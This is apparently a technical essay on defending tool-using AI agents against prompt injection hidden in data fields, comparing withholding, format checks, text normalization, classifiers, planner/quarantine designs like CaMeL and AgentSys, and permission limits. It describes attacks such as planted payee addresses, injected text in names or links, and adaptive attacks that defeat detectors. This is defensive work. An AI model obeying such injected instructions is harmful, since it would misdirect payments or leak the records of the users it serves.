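References don't help when the model has to read the value. An agent that sees only "link 1" can't tell the sales staff which trade fair a customer came from. If the agent opens the link, the page is a new tool result that needs its own check. The system in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) refuses to fetch an untrusted address unless the site is on an approved list. When it refuses, it gives the model a fixed reason that never quotes the untrusted content.

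### Enforcing formats

For a field with a fixed format, software can check the value without a language model. For example, it can convert the creation date from text into a date, reject the value if the conversion fails, and write the date out as a new string. The date is then the only part of the original text that reaches the model. Following the principle of minimal requisite fidelity, the developer can also drop detail that the task doesn't need, such as the time of day.

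Some harmless values, such as dates that an older system stored in a different order, will fail the check. Instead of stopping the task, the application can withhold those values or send them to the classifier.

A value can pass a format check and still be wrong. Yu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to pay a doctor. If planted text gives the attacker's email address as the doctor's, the address passes any format check and the attacker gets the money.

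Free text has no format to enforce, but a developer can restrict what the main agent learns from it. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi et al., 2025) describes a system with two agents. A quarantined agent reads the untrusted text but can't choose the system's actions. It can pass the main agent only whole numbers, decimals, yes/no answers and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance.

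In their shopping test, the quarantined agent turned each customer review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for its relevance. The scores have 121 possible combinations, or about 6.9 bits, and contain no text. In a bug-fixing test, the quarantined agent identified each suspicious file by its number on a list, and ordinary software converted the number back into the file's location.

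| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The restriction didn't reduce the agent's performance when a few scores or time slots held what it needed. It reduced performance a lot in bug fixing, where the explanation in the bug report matters and most of it doesn't fit into numbers and lists. Choosing what the quarantined agent should return for that task also took considerable testing. The method doesn't stop deception, since someone can still write a false review that gets a score of 10.

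Jacob and colleagues fixed the questions in advance, but in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) let the agent ask its own. Their software replaces reviews, comments and other untrusted parts of a web page with labelled placeholders. When the agent asks a quarantined model about a placeholder, the agent specifies whether the answer must be a number, a date, a yes/no answer or a choice from a list. None of the attacks in their tests succeeded. On ten test websites, three models completed about as many tasks as before, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost.

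Someone has to mark the untrusted parts of each page. Nikolić and colleagues did this by hand for GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit, which took 15 to 30 rules per site. The guarantee holds only if those rules correctly identify what outsiders can write, and FIDES also depends on identifying this correctly.

### What changes in the bakery's record

The next table shows which yes/no entries for the bakery supplier's six fields change if the supplier either withholds all uninspected data or enforces formats.

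| Field | Withholding uninspected data | Enforcing formats |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Model receives: Yes → No (it gets a reference) | Monitor inspects: No → Yes (digits only) |
| Creation date | Model receives: Yes → No | Monitor inspects: No → Yes (a valid date) |
| Owner | Model receives: Yes → No | Monitor inspects: No → Yes (a name on the staff list) |
| Name | No change | No change |
| Notes | No change | No change |
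| Source link | Model receives: Yes → No (it gets a reference) | Outsider can write: Yes → No (the software substitutes a campaign from a fixed list) |

Either approach stops the model from reading fields the filter skips, but only the change to the source link was necessary, because outsiders can't write to the other three skipped fields. Withholding all four would prevent the agent from saying when a customer signed up or who is responsible for the account.

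Checking the formats of the other three fields takes little effort and protects against later changes. If the supplier imports account names into the identifier field, the digits-only check will reject them on the first day. Withholding the field would also keep those names from the model, but it wouldn't alert anyone to the change.

### Using one standard form

The filter and the model can receive the same fields but different versions of the text. Text can contain invisible characters, or letters from another alphabet that look like Latin ones. Some filters standardise text before they check it. The rule-based layer in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) converts look-alike letters and decodes common encodings before it searches for attack phrases. This can improve detection, but if the application standardises only the filter's copy, the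 model still reads the original.

The application should convert text to a standard form before the filter or the model receives it, as a traffic normalizer does with packets. If a tool result contains the same record as JSON and as text, the application can keep the JSON and generate a new text copy from it. It then standardises the characters, logs its changes, and gives the same result to the filter and the model.

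The log matters because the conversion can destroy evidence of an attack. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends checking both the original and the standard form, and raising an alert when the conversion removes hidden characters.

*STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026), a study of hidden messages in model output, compares cleaning every text with cleaning only the texts a detector has flagged. The second method leaves anything the detector misses unchanged. It would be a poor choice where a filter skips some data fields, because the classifier can't flag a field it never receives.

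*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, reports that standardising characters adds negligible overhead. It also found that standardising text during detection helped, but standardising the training data hurt because the detector no longer learned from manipulated examples. A team that adds this step to an injection classifier should test for the same effect.

Aggressive conversion can damage legitimate data. Removing accents misspells some customers' names, and removing invisible characters can change how letters join in some languages. The application can make only mild changes to the copy that the classifier and the model share, and have the classifier also score a more heavily simplified copy. The classifier still examines everything the model receives. For database lookups, the software should keep the original identifier, since one changed character could prevent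 a match.

Converting text to a standard form doesn't make the classifier score a field it skips, and it leaves an injection in plain English unchanged. *enclawed* (2026) describes a gateway that cleans text in this way and marks lines that imitate system messages, but doesn't present the gateway as a complete defence.

### Inspecting every field

The developer can also turn the field filter off and rely on a classifier that handles structured data. StackOne made this more practical by retraining its classifier on harmless business records. According to its newer figures, turning the filter off adds less than one false alarm per 100 harmless payloads and very little delay. That seems acceptable for a short task, but less so for one with many tool results.

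The classifier's training data should include links and identifiers that contain injections as well as harmless ones. Otherwise, the classifier could learn that such fields are always safe, which would reduce false alarms but leave the attacks undetected.

Giving the skipped fields a separate check takes less computation. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) describes a browser agent whose software sends trusted content straight to the main agent and suspicious content to a second agent that can't use tools. A business application could sort skipped fields in a similar way, using a simple format check to let valid identifiers through and send everything else to the classifier.

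Every extra detector can add false alarms. When Munirathinam added one that compares text with known attacks, false alarms on 339 harmless prompts rose from 3 to 13. The same detector greatly improved detection on another dataset, but the number of attacks it caught fell from 19 of 20 to none when an attacker adapted to it.

False alarms also matter less if they don't stop the task. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) removes instructions aimed at AI systems from a tool result and delivers the rest. A mistake then removes a few words instead of the whole result. This approach suits emails and notes better than identifiers, because an identifier with a piece missing is useless.

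### Planning before the untrusted data arrives

Any classifier will miss some injections, including some in fields that it examines. CaMeL, a 2025 system, limits what a missed injection can do. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains how the earlier system works. Before any outside data arrives, a planning model receives only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. Ordinary software runs the program and calls the tools. When a step requires reading untrusted text, a quarantined model extracts the needed value, and the software records where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy uses those records to allow or deny the call.

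Suppose someone in sales asks the agent to add Orchard Street Bakery's preferred delivery time to the drivers' list. The program looks up the record, has the quarantined model extract a time from the notes, and adds it to the list. An injection in the notes or the source link can't add a step that deletes the record, even if no classifier examined those fields, because the program is already written.

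The injection can still change the delivery time. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, gives a more serious example for the basic two-model design without CaMeL's policies. An injected email makes the quarantined model copy notes into its reply, which the program then sends. The attacker gets the notes without adding a tool call. A policy can prevent this if someone has specified who may read the notes.

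CaMeL can make an agent much less useful. In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested it with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 30.0% of harmless tasks, compared with 63.5% when unprotected, and used 6.09 million tokens instead of 0.82 million. For the stronger GPT-4o, Bhagwatkar and colleagues cite a published completion rate of 53.6% with CaMeL, compared with 83.0% for their unprotected agent.

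Some plans depend on what the data contains. For example, an agent that should create a calendar event only if an email requests a meeting must first learn something about the email. The FIDES researchers classify 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks as this kind, but more than 40% of its banking and Slack tasks. FIDES can handle such a case by asking a quarantined model a yes/no question, which lets only one bit of untrusted information into the plan.

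*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also points out that features of Python make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow, so a company that needs such proofs might want a stricter language.

### Keeping raw results out of the main agent's context

Wen and colleagues' AgentSys lets the agent plan as it goes. Before each tool call, the main agent lists the fields it needs, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent reads the raw result and returns only those fields, and the software then discards the worker's context. If the worker tries to call a tool that changes something, a separate model first compares the call with the user's request.

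This reduces the number of times the main agent processes an injection. In tasks with four tool calls and no defence, attacks in the first result succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% for those in the second. This suggests that an injection does more harm the longer it stays in the context.

| Arrangement (GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo) | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
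| No defence | 30.7% | 63.5% |
| Worker agents only | 2.2% | 56.1% |
| Full AgentSys | 0.8% | 64.4% |

The full system used 3.25 million tokens, about four times as many as the unprotected agent. When an automated attacker repeatedly refined its injections, the attack success rate rose to 2.1% overall and to 6.9% in the banking tasks.

AgentSys is less strict than type restrictions because the requested fields can contain text. A customer could put an instruction in the name field, and the worker might return it as part of the name. The software that accepts the worker's answer checks only that it is a valid JSON object, so it doesn't enforce the list of requested fields. *Twin Agent* (2026) takes a similar approach, in which one agent reads untrusted material and sends limited hints to another that can act. Both designs give the main agent more information than a number or a yes/no answer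 would, but offer a weaker guarantee.

### Restricting what the agent may do

Restricted permissions limit the damage even if the main agent follows an injection. The bakery supplier's sales agent only looks up customers, so the supplier can give it an account that can't change or delete records.

An agent that takes actions needs finer controls. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent whose surrounding software treats every tool call as an untrusted request and checks it against permissions stored outside the conversation. Even if text in a tool result leads the model to request an action, the software allows it only if the stored permissions cover it.

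A permitted action can still have the wrong target, as when an agent that is allowed to send email sends a customer list to an attacker. The system in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) therefore checks sensitive values such as recipients. It allows the action only if the user's request authorises the value and the value came from a permitted source. In the doctor example, the check could refuse an address that came from an email if the rules require recipients to come from the company's directory. It wouldn't stop harmful text in a message to an authorised recipient.

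SecureClaw's remaining failures show how hard it is to write precise rules. Four of the 629 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, and all four used actions that the policy allowed but applied them to the wrong person or object. The policy check took only about 15 milliseconds, so the main burden is writing good rules.

### Comparing the remedies

The figures in the table come from tests with different models and tasks, so they indicate rough costs and can't rank the methods precisely.

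| Remedy | Coverage | Delay and cost | False alarms | Lost usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold uninspected data | Every skipped field, but not injections that the classifier misses | Almost none with fixed rules; extra model calls if a model selects the data | None added by fixed rules | The agent can't use what it doesn't receive; references recover part of this |
| Enforce formats or types | Injected text in restricted fields, but not false values | Very little for simple checks; 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost for typed questions about web pages | Harmless values in unusual formats | None in two of Jacob and colleagues' tests; a drop from 68.3% to 45.0% in the third |
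| Use one standard form | Differences between two versions of a text, but not skipped fields | Very little | Could go up or down | Can damage names and some scripts |
| Inspect every field | All delivered data, but the classifier still misses some injections | About 4 ms per payload for StackOne | 0.96% instead of 0.32% for StackOne | More harmless tasks stopped |
| Separate planning and restrict permissions | Harmful actions, whichever field the injection was in | About 4 times the tokens for AgentSys and 7 times for CaMeL | Policies can refuse legitimate actions | None for AgentSys; about half of completed tasks for CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini |

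When the filter skips a few known fields, format checks and references seem like the best option because they need no extra model calls and the developer can verify them completely. Separate planning adds much more overhead, but it also protects against injections in emails and notes, which format checks can't validate. That overhead is probably justified for an agent that can move money or send confidential data, but may not be for one that only looks up delivery times.

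### When a field filter is still worth keeping

A field filter is safe if the application validates or withholds whatever the filter skips. For a filter like StackOne's, which guesses a string's type from its shape, the application can add a fixed check on the skipped strings. It passes valid UUIDs and timestamps to the model unscored, and either sends any other string to the classifier or replaces it with a reference. This check catches sentences that the filter mistakes for identifiers.

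The arrangement should preserve much of the reduction in false alarms, because genuine UUIDs and timestamps still bypass the classifier. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the reduction remains. The benefit will be small for StackOne's current classifier, which raises few false alarms even without the filter, and larger for a classifier that often flags identifiers.

Opaque tokens are harder to validate because they have no standard format. A rule that allows only letters, digits and a maximum length would still accept a short instruction with the spaces removed. The filter can safely skip a token that the supplier's own server generated, but if the token came from an outsider, the application should give the model a reference to it instead of the token itself.

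New fields also need a default. If the application sends every unfamiliar field to the classifier until someone has confirmed its format or source, a change in a supplier's software might cause some false alarms, but it won't let a new field reach the model unchecked.
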